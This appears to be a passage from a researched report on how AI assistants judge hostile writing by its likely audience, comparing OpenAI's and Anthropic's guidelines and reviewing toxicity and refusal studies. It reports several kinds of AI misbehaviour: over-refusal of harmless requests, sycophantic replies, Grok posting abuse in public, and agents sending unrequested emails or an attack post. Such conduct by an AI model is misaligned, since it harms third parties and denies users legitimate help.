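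OpenAI also wanted its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but within limits. In one example, a user is frightened of a stranger outside their home, and the assistant says it is contacting the police. OpenAI rejects this reply as "overstepping".

### Misuse after the reply

OpenAI accepts that a model can't prevent every misuse of what it writes. For example, a shopkeeper may ask how people commonly shoplift, and a thief may ask the same question while pretending to own a shop. OpenAI calls the thief's deception human misuse and may act against the user's account. It also says that violations such as spam and scams are hard to deal with in the model because they concern "how content is used after it is generated".

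An insulting letter fits that description well, since it can hurt Colin only if it reaches him. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid people to use its services for threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation. The model can therefore write the letter, and the company can act against the dispatcher if she uses it to harass him.

OpenAI rarely learns what happens to text that a user copies out of a chat. Colin could complain only after he had been hurt, and he may not know that ChatGPT wrote the letter. Closing the dispatcher's account would not undo the damage. Acting after the harm works better against a repeat spammer than against someone who sends one cruel email.

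### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities. The larger revision came on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address.

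The rules on hateful content and abuse are probably still in place, though the evidence is indirect. Newsroom America's summary of the changes mentions neither. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" principles unchanged. But those principles concern atrocities, weapons, mass surveillance and the like, so the wording on slurs may still have changed.

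OpenAI uses the angry email to show how a model can avoid two mistakes. The first is following instructions too literally or trying to win the user's approval in the moment. The second is privately deciding what the user "really" wants and acting on that, which OpenAI considers paternalistic.

The passage is about the sender's regret, not the reader's feelings. The dispatcher might never regret an email that humiliates her manager, Colin. Two of the five values around which OpenAI reorganised the document do apply to him. One is minimising harm, since hurting him is a foreseeable result of an email designed to do so. The other is care, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Neither value settles how much his hurt should count against her wish to send the email.

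Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint fits the angry email fairly well, because few people would object to a gentle reminder or defend a model that secretly refuses to send the message. The difficult case is a user who has heard the reminder and still wants the email crueller.

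A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec addresses audiences more directly. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, a model should weigh the benefit of using something it remembers against several risks, including that the information will reach the wrong audience. Something that suits a private reply may not belong in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a woman who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant, and it must not reveal the pregnancy (Loupia, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, 2026).

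The same rule would protect the dispatcher. If she calls Colin a coward on Friday night and asks for a routine email to him about shifts on Monday, the model should keep Friday's anger out of it. KIberblick adds that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so asking for a savage letter once shouldn't make her later messages harsher. This is audience-sensitive assessment, but it covers what the model carries between conversations, not whether it should write the savage letter.

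Two smaller changes also matter. According to Mowshowitz, the rule on controlling side effects, which in 2025 listed sending emails as an example, moved from root level to user level. Users can therefore ask an agent to be less cautious about sending emails, though Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that the move changes little in practice. Under the second change, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. An assistant may therefore take the dispatcher's side against Colin if she says "Tonight I want you on my side," but not just because she is furious.

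The 2025 edition also had guidance for conversations about mental health, though it is unclear whether that covers rage over a lost promotion. It told models to acknowledge the user's feelings, never to quit the conversation, and to help the user feel heard instead of focusing on fixing the problem. That is a good reason not to turn her away for swearing. But Nils and Rimé's results suggest that an assistant that only made her feel heard would probably leave much of her anger in place.

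### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain that the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. They concede that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate, but object that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They give the example of a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the user. Such a model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

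OpenAI's approved reply to "I want to shoot someone" is close to that rule. But a person who has just said those words needs a referral much more than someone upset about a promotion.

Askell and colleagues also write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", so Claude has to justify refusing to deal with the dispatcher's letter. They distinguish the people Claude acts for, here the dispatcher, from others whose interests it should consider, here Colin. Claude should respect the dispatcher's right to make decisions about her own life, look for the goal behind her request and consider her long-term wellbeing. She may be asking for a hurtful letter when she wants someone to correct the record. Whether to send the letter is her decision, but Claude should also consider its effect on Colin.

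Under the constitution, Claude should weigh the risks of a potentially harmful request against the benefits of helping, which can include emotional ones. It considers the probability of harm, given the plausible reasons for the request, and the severity of that harm, including whether it can be reversed. It also considers breadth, which is the number of people affected, and counterfactual impact, which is how much Claude's help adds to what the user could do without it. Claude adds almost nothing by supplying the word "coward", which the dispatcher can write herself, but it may add a great deal if she asks which of Colin's weaknesses to attack to hurt him most.

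The constitution also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm it facilitates, which happens through somebody else's free choice. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. If Claude drafts the letter and the dispatcher emails it, Claude has facilitated the harm. If Claude is working as an agent and sends the letter itself, it is closer to causing the harm directly, even though she told it to. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked for, such as an extra insult it adds to the letter.

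Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask for a furious letter to their manager and say they won't send it. Most are probably telling the truth, but some will send it, and a few may already be harassing the manager. One angry letter does limited damage, so the best policy is probably to help, perhaps with a suggestion to wait until morning before sending anything. If they instead ask for a public post that includes when their manager is alone, most of them may still be harmless, but one of them could get somebody killed, so Claude should leave that detail out for everyone.

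In this exercise, Claude considers who might be writing, whereas audience-sensitive assessment depends on who will read the text. Both affect its estimate of the probability of harm, because imagining the senders includes imagining what each will do with the text. Claude is also choosing a policy for all the senders, so it can decline without accusing the dispatcher of anything.

The constitution treats threats separately. In another of its examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but not if he says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude may then address his stated intent, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he claims he was joking. That is stricter than the Virginia school guidelines, but unlike a school team, Claude can't check his explanation with witnesses.

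### The manager's letter under both sets of rules

Suppose the dispatcher asks an assistant to write the letter, using the words "liar" and "coward" but no slur or threat. The table applies OpenAI's 2025 rules and Anthropic's constitution to each of the letter's four destinations.

| Destination | OpenAI's 2025 rules | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the assistant | The model may write the insults if she explicitly asks. | Harm to Colin is very unlikely. Her relief counts in favour of helping, and her long-term wellbeing may count against it. |
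| Unsent letter | The same answer | Nearly the same, with some chance that she sends it later |
| Email to Colin | She can still have the insults, but not a threat or help with illegal harassment. No clear answer on a legal letter meant to wound. | Colin will probably be hurt, through her choice to send it. No fixed answer, but good reason to suggest a firm letter without the insults. |
| Public post | The same as for the email. No clear answer on details of Colin's routine. | More people read it and she can't take it back, so there is more reason to decline the insults or tone them down. |

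OpenAI's abuse rule treats all the destinations alike unless a threat or illegal act is involved. Anthropic's factors become steadily less favourable to helping from the chat to the public post, but they set no point at which Claude should stop. Two careful people could therefore apply them to the email and disagree about whether Claude should help.

The sentence about Colin locking up alone on Thursdays shows a gap in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI told its models to protect people's private information, but also to reformat personal data that users supply, such as the phone numbers in an alumni directory. The dispatcher already knows Colin's routine. A model that copied that routine into her public post could follow the second instruction exactly and still defeat the purpose of the first.

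Now suppose she wants the letter to include a slur about disabled people. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse to write the slur but may correct the spelling of one she has already written, whichever of the four destinations the letter is for.

Anthropic's constitution is less definite. Its short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons, doesn't include using slurs. The values Anthropic asks Claude to weigh include fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Both count heavily against the public post, which disabled strangers would read, and the email, which would attack Colin for walking with a cane. In the private chat, the harm factors alone hardly distinguish the slur from "coward", because nobody else would read either word. Claude might still decline on ethical grounds, since Anthropic wants it to have good values as well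 as weigh harm, so the constitution doesn't settle the question.

### Arguments over rules and judgement

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends its ranking of instructions by arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious objection to relying on a model's judgement. An assistant with millions of users that toned down every angry letter to a manager could make it harder for employees to speak bluntly to their bosses. But OpenAI can't avoid moral decisions altogether. It made one when it put its rule on hatred of protected groups at root level and its rule on cruelty to individuals lower down.

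In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticized an earlier version from the opposite direction. He argued that a purely deontological approach, one of duties and prohibitions, looks doomed as models become more capable, and that rules at the same level can conflict. He saw an even wider contrast between the October 2026 edition and the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution, and regretted that OpenAI had removed references to kindness and loving humanity. OpenAI had classed such material as style, but it can affect the substance of an angry letter. The 2025 edition told models to assume, unless they had evidence otherwise, that users lean slightly towards kindness, which gave a model some reason to offer the dispatcher a gentler draft.

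Anthropic's own reasoning also offers a case against relying on judgement here. Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules make sense when errors would do serious harm, when a model's judgement may be too unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a rule. The first condition applies only weakly, because one cruel letter isn't a catastrophe. The third applies quite well, because anyone can type "I won't send it" and Claude can't check whether it's true. On this basis, a firm rule against slurs is easier to defend than one against insults, since the dispatcher loses little if she has to type the slur herself.

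Neither company has an accepted outside standard to follow. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note that there is little independent guidance on writing these documents, and they list eight open problems.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, as revised in December 2024, barred people from "generating or distributing" content that facilitates hatred, harassment, bullying or the insulting of others. "Generating" seems to cover the dispatcher's letter even if she never sends it, but "facilitates" suggests the policy doesn't apply, since an unsent letter doesn't help anyone insult Colin. Google allowed educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions, but named none for private anger. Its separate guidelines for the Gemini app ruled out replies containing malicious attacks,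 bullying or threats against individuals as well as groups. As written, those guidelines gave Colin more protection than OpenAI's default, which a user could switch off.

Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 for people to run on their own computers. The model's acceptable use policy forbade users to engage in or facilitate harassment, abuse, threats or bullying, but it didn't tell the model how to reply. Meta had little chance of enforcing the policy against someone running the model on her own laptop.

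Meta's internal rules for its own chatbot were more permissive in one respect. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the rules banned hate speech but let the chatbot write statements demeaning people for their protected characteristics, including a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising it. Such an argument can be made without slurs, so a reviewer who looked only for offensive words would miss it. It would also be more useful to someone trying to spread contempt than a slur typed in anger would be.

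In 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told users in fairly general terms to obey the law and not to harm people. Grok also answers people on the social network X, where its replies are known to be public. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks there and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI had instructed Grok to match the tone of the post. In a private chat, a similar instruction might only have led an assistant to swear along with an angry user, but on X anyone could read the result.

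## Can language models judge hostile words in context?

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect their models to take some account of who will read a text, which only works if the models can. If the dispatcher says her letter is going to Colin, a model only has to recognise context she has stated. If she doesn't say, it has to infer the destination from clues, such as a request to keep the letter short enough for a text message. If she falsely says she is writing a scene for a play, it has to avoid being misled. Most of the research so far tests only whether models use stated context, and a model that does this very well could still be easy to fool.

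### Detectors that judged the wording

For years, websites screened comments with classifiers that processed one comment at a time. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if its author was African American. Some of this bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

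*HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short test sentences, each designed to expose a particular weakness in a hate speech detector. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), 81 of the sentences contain slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed for friendly use, and 173 quote hateful statements to condemn them. Perspective API, a Google tool that many platforms used, wrongly labeled most sentences in both categories as hateful. A detector with this weakness might flag the dispatcher for telling the personnel department exactly what Colin had called her.

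Other research seemed to suggest that context rarely matters. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. A comment like "Great argument!" is hard to judge without knowing that it answers someone who has just called another editor stupid. The groups disagreed about only 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. Nine of these looked toxic only with context, and four only without it.

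That percentage is low mainly because most Wikipedia comments are harmless with or without context. The annotators who saw no context called 11 comments toxic, and those who saw the context judged four of those non-toxic. With so few cases, and different people in each group, some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement. All the comments were public, so the study can't show how people would judge the same words in private.

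Pavlopoulos and colleagues also found that giving classifiers the previous comment did not make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), explains that context-dependent comments were so rare in the data that handling them well barely changed a classifier's score, even though classifiers made more errors on those comments. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) notes that in earlier studies, classifiers given context did no better than those without it, and sometimes did worse.

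Chatbots then made the same mistake by refusing harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) tested them with safe questions that sound dangerous. One version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and replied that the question was not meaningful. The researchers called the cause "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted too strongly to particular words.

### What has changed

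Refusals as crude as the balloon one have become rare. Stanford AIMS Lab, whose *XSTest* page covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of XSTest's prompts. But they refused 15 to 45 per cent of the prompts in *FalseReject* (2025), a newer collection of harmless questions that are harder to tell from harmful ones.

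Some refusals come from a separate safety classifier rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set of prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote a refusal to 6.2 per cent, and the classifier blocked a further 17.4 per cent. So if a company wants its assistant to tolerate private swearing, improving the model's judgement may not be enough, because a filter that runs before the model replies could still block the dispatcher's message.

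Language models still have difficulty recognizing reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and members of the affected community had judged whether the writer's use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study measured the systems' agreement with those judgments using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, and nearly every score for the n-word was negative. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

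Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt improved GPT-4o and some other models but made two worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved mostly by becoming more lenient. Its estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Models that explained their decisions started repeating words from the definitions, whichever label they chose. Explaining a rule to a model may therefore affect its stated reasons more than its accuracy.

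These results probably understate what the best models can do now, because all eight systems date from 2024 or earlier. WildGuard was also built for conversations with chatbots, not for posts. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, because the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a description of the task. A person who saw the slur without knowing who wrote it might also guess badly.

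Automatic toxicity scores can still reflect a message's topic rather than its writer's attitude. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people debated with chatbots, and their messages scored as far more toxic on a non-political topic than on a political one. They were mostly repeating a phrase from their assigned position, that something "makes people stupid". When the researchers masked the topic's keywords, about 90 per cent of the difference disappeared.

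Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that such errors come from looking for toxicity in the text itself. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience interprets a message as breaking a norm and feels stress because of it. On their account, a vicious message in Chinese is low in toxicity if the recipient can't read Chinese, though it may still be morally indefensible. Ordinary detectors measure only how strongly the words would break the norms of an assumed, average setting.

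This is a strong form of audience-sensitive assessment. The unsent letter would score low for its effect on Colin, because he has no reaction to it. But the definition is easier to apply after someone has received a message than before, when an assistant has to predict the reaction. A reader's stress also doesn't show whether the writer is planning to attack him.

### CASE-Bench

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models change their judgement of a request when its context changes. It uses 450 requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests when models refuse, and gives each a safe and an unsafe context, making 900 items.

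The contexts follow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting. *Context Reasoner* (2025) lists the five things the theory considers: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves. For example, if the dispatcher tells the person covering her shift that Colin locks up alone on Thursdays, the information reaches someone who needs it for work. If she posts the same sentence in a thread full of people who hate him, the recipients and the conditions have changed.

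About 21 people judged each item, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Sun and colleagues calculated beforehand how many people they would need to detect a real difference. They report that context substantially influenced people's judgements, and chance is very unlikely to explain this influence (p < 0.0001). The p-value does not measure how large the influence was.

The table shows how often each model's judgement matched that of most of the people.

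| Model | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% |
| Qwen2 72B | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (based on Llama 3) | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |

A model that ignored context would give the same answer to both versions of a request, so it would get exactly one right whenever people judged the two differently. All seven models scored between 78 and 89 per cent, which suggests that they all made some use of context. Larger models did not always do better, since GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

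Sun and colleagues found that commercial models in particular disagreed with people in safe contexts. These models tended to judge something unsafe even when the context gave good reason to think it was safe. If the same is true of hostile language, they would most often misjudge cases like the dispatcher's private letter. All seven models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

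The test is also easier than ordinary conversation because it states the context clearly and truthfully. *ContextLens* (2026) criticizes most earlier research on privacy and safety for assuming that "a perfect context is provided". Angry people rarely specify who will receive their messages or under what conditions.

### Changing the recipient, setting or purpose

Some newer studies keep a request or a piece of information the same and change its context. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) paired the same request with a picture of either a safe or an unsafe scene. The picture had only a slight effect on Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, which flagged a danger in 55.3 per cent of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45.3 per cent of its answers about safe ones. In 117 of the 150 pairs, changing the scene did not change whether the model flagged a danger.

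Other studies vary the recipient of personal information. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), two shoppers are comparing laptops when one asks for the other's address. In a second version, the person asking works for a courier firm but isn't arranging a delivery. This design separates a person's job from what they are doing at the time. For instance, a personnel officer is a suitable reader for the dispatcher's complaint when handling it at work, but not when chatting with Colin's neighbours at a party.

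*Capable but Careless* (2026) applies contextual integrity to agents that operate a computer, testing whether they disclose personal information inappropriately. In Fu, Qin and colleagues' *CI-Work*, agents had to pass on the information a workplace task needed and withhold sensitive details. They failed to protect those details in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. That is worrying for anyone who vents to an agent that also writes her work emails, though these tests covered confidential information rather than insults.

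Models also adjust to recipients in ways unrelated to harm. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 wrote more formally to women than to men. A change in tone is therefore weak evidence that a model has accounted for how its words will affect the reader.

Purpose is harder to study because people with opposite aims often need the same words. Scale Labs' *Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2 per cent of them outright. The students had to name the attacks they were trying to stop, so their questions looked like an attacker's.

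Stating a good purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an experiment that asked four models to rewrite harmful questions as safe ones. Some refused more often when the prompt said the work was for AI safety research. The experiment used only 100 questions, but it suggests that a model may treat an explanation as a warning sign. The dispatcher's "I'm not going to send this" could have the same effect by drawing attention to the possibility that she might send it.

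### A test of private and public use

None of these studies keeps a hostile text the same and changes only whether it will leave the conversation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by collecting a few hundred texts like the dispatcher's letter and giving each one to a model several times, changing a single sentence. For the dispatcher's letter, one version would say that she will delete it, another that she will email it to Colin, and a third that she will post it with his full name. A fourth would include an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to show how much the model's replies vary anyway.

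For each version, the researchers would record whether the model helped, how harsh its writing was, and what it left out. They would also ask people to judge the same versions without seeing the model's replies. A model that judged by audience should change its response where people think the audience matters, while one that judged only the wording would respond in much the same way to every version.

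The collection would need some polite but dangerous sentences, such as the one about the back gate, and some harmless ones, such as a birthday greeting. If the model also became cautious about posting the greeting, it would be reacting to the post being public rather than to the harm it might cause. Researchers should also test the model separately as a listener and as a writer, since a company may want different behaviour in each role.

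### Judging well and replying badly

Even a model that passed such a test might not act on its judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models evaluated the posts independently, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the writer at fault 94 per cent of the time, and a small Qwen model 58 per cent. When the models replied to the writers directly, they became more agreeable or avoided taking a position. So a model might recognise that a letter will humiliate Colin and still tell the dispatcher that it is fair.

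*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), a study from Lancaster University, shows how much the wording of a task can affect what a model writes. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper used five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT everything said so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker. They then compared its answer with what that speaker had really said.

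The researchers gave each turn a rudeness score based on its insulting phrases, rude words, use of "you" and length. The humans scored about half a point higher than ChatGPT on average. ChatGPT relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27 per cent of its turns and 9 per cent of the human ones. When one man threatened another's face, ChatGPT suggested the reply "real tough guy, aren't you?" A filter for offensive words would miss that insult.

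ChatGPT's suggestions also became ruder as the arguments went on, by about a point every 15 turns. They included "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car". Occasionally ChatGPT was ruder than the real speaker. One woman had said "Excuse me" and politely asked a man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to "get a grip".

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the growing record of a hostile conversation can override a model's safeguards. But they had asked ChatGPT to predict what people in an argument would say. A furious man in a car park may well threaten to scratch someone's car, so a threat like that can be a good prediction. The people in these arguments also tended to get ruder, and ChatGPT always received their real words rather than its own earlier suggestions. Its rising rudeness could simply mean that it was following the argument accurately.

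The study shows that someone can get a ready-made threat by asking ChatGPT what a person would plausibly say. If the dispatcher asked what someone in her position might text Colin next, she could get a message that would be just as threatening if she sent it. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT insults its users or becomes hostile when they insult it, because nobody was rude to it or asked it to help with a quarrel of their own. The researchers also didn't test a different prompt, such as what the speaker ought to say.

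### Unstated and false context

The Lancaster researchers told ChatGPT who was speaking to whom. Models often have to work this out for themselves, and the evidence that they can is weaker. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had a language model write background information for posts whose hatred was only implied, then gave this information to a hate speech classifier. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, rose by up to 3 points for tweets and 6 for memes. This shows that a model can supply some of the cultural knowledge needed to understand a post, but not that it can work out who will read it.

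A person's aims may also become clear only over several messages. Liu, Kim and colleagues point out in *MTMCS-Bench* that most tests of this kind use a single exchange and so miss harmful intentions that emerge gradually. They built pairs of longer conversations about images, with one safe and one unsafe conversation in each pair. The dispatcher's case needs a similar test that uses only text.

Resisting false context is harder still, because a lie and a true statement can use exactly the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. The paper distinguishes the text of a request from the intention behind it and the setting where the answer will be used. A probe has no independent evidence of the intention or the setting. The paper concludes that probes can detect risk but should not decide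 whether the context makes a request acceptable. A larger model can reason about a user's story in more detail, but it also can't check the story without another source of information.

During the parking experiment, ChatGPT sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the abuse was for an academic project and would not hurt anyone. They could truthfully say yes, but a liar could give the same answer. A model can detect when an explanation doesn't fit the request, as when a supposed playwright wants the villain to have Colin's full name and email address. It can also assess whether its answer would be dangerous even if the explanation were true. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, was designed partly around this problem, because a reply that looks harmless when the prompt describes it as fiction or research can still increase the risk to a child. Its automated judges check for such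 framing before they rate a reply. Removing that check lowered their agreement with human raters only slightly, from 79.6 to 78.7 per cent.

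## How can an assistant decide when it cannot see where its words will go?

The assistant can't check whether the dispatcher keeps her promise never to send her letter to Colin Marsh. It can still make a reasonable guess, because people who plan to send something often ask for it differently from people who don't. Sometimes it doesn't need to guess, because it will send the message itself.

### Signs of a destination

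The most obvious sign is what the user says, but a statement that they will send the words is more reliable than a statement that they won't. If the dispatcher writes "I'm emailing this to Colin tonight," the assistant can believe her, since she has little to gain by inventing it. If she writes "I'm not going to send this," she may mean it and then change her mind, or she may have learned that saying so gets her a harsher letter.

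The form of a request is harder to fake without giving up some useful help. Someone who asks for a subject line or a typo check probably has a reader in mind, as does someone who wants a letter translated into a language that the target speaks and she doesn't. Addressing Colin as "you" is a much weaker sign, because people also do that in letters their therapists have told them not to send.

A sign is useful if senders show it more or less often than other people do. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for a furious letter will send it. If 60 of those 100 ask for a subject line, and so do 45 of the other 900, then 57 per cent of the people who ask for one are senders. Suppose also that 40 of the senders promise to keep the letter private, along with 720 of the others. Only about 5 per cent of the people who make the promise are senders, compared with 10 per cent of everyone who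 asked for a letter. In this invented example, the promise is useful evidence even though some people lie. It stops being useful if senders find out that it works and start making it as often as everyone else.

An assistant can learn from its system prompt what product it is part of. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was previously called xAI, publishes prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot that answers people on X. A developer can give a model different instructions for one-on-one conversations and public replies. Outsiders can't always rely on the published versions. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this text had never appeared in xAI's published prompts.

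A system prompt also describes only where a product's text normally goes. The dispatcher can copy a letter from a private journal app as easily as from any other program.

### Private chats, email agents and public replies

When the dispatcher has to copy a letter out of a chatbot, she has several chances to stop before sending it. If an agent handles her email, she loses most of those chances, and some agents send messages on their own initiative.

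On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an email from an AI agent thanking him for his work. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project that gives AI models computers and open-ended goals, and nobody had asked it to write to Pike in particular. In February 2026, another AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. No angry person wrote either the friendly email or the hostile post.

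If the dispatcher tells an agent to email Colin, the letter's destination is clear. The agent can also offer to delay sending it, for instance by leaving it in her drafts folder or scheduling it for eight the next morning.

When a bot replies in public, its words are certain to be transmitted. In March 2026, people on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it posted abuse about Islam and Hinduism in reply. Elliott reports in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that it also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. When an account with Celtic branding asked it to be vulgar about Rangers, a rival Scottish club, Grok posted comments about the 1971 disaster at Rangers' stadium.

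When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that football fans aren't a protected group under hate speech law. It described the post as "an AI's prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter" and added, "Different context." But Grok had posted the joke where bereaved families who hadn't asked for it could read it. Its defence would be fair for a crude joke in a private chat, where the only reader had requested it.

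Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X about the posts. X's head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, told a committee of MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that the company had acted on the posts, according to Vibe 107.6, but by then people had already read them.

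Elon Musk identified part of the problem after the July 2025 posts, when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI called that episode an isolated incident, The Decoder reports, but eight months later users were again getting Grok to write abuse just by asking for it. A public bot has to treat the person who writes a prompt as one reader among many, and often as the reader least likely to be hurt.

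### How private text gets out

Text most often leaves a private chat because the user copies it. The dispatcher may intend to keep her letter to herself, then change her mind after seeing an email from Colin on Saturday.

People sometimes publish a chat without meaning to. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google searches turned up nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, but many had apparently not understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button created a public web page. Meta's AI app had a public feed where some users posted conversations about their health or legal problems, apparently without realising that strangers could see them. If the dispatcher had shared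 her letter with her sister through one of these links, Colin might have found it by searching for his name.

Courts can also order a company to keep or hand over conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its models' output as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI called the order "sweeping" and "invasive", and Wang replied that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). In June, Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand, reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025). So a person who deleted an angry letter that month may have thought it was gone, though OpenAI still had to keep a copy.

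Lawyers looking for copied newspaper articles are unlikely to be interested in Colin. The risk of a court order is greater if the target of his words is suing. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court gave OpenAI four days to hand a man's chat logs to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, who accuses him of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

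These leaks are probably much rarer than a change of mind, and an assistant can do little to prevent them. But it can limit the damage by leaving out Colin's surname and the firm's name when a private letter doesn't need them.

### The Jane Doe lawsuit

The woman in that case is suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed on 9 April, alleges that private conversations turned into harassment. No court has yet ruled on whether this is true.

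Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to make sense of their breakup. It took his side, and described his swearing at her as a "strategic move designed to sever emotional ties". It then wrote dozens of psychological reports about her. One gave her a final score of 26 per cent across twelve kinds of behaviour, and another gave her ex an integrity score of 96 per cent. Several mentioned a "Clinical APA hybrid" citation style, which does not exist, apparently to suggest the authority of the American Psychological Association. Doe says that he sent this material to her family, friends, business associates and managers.

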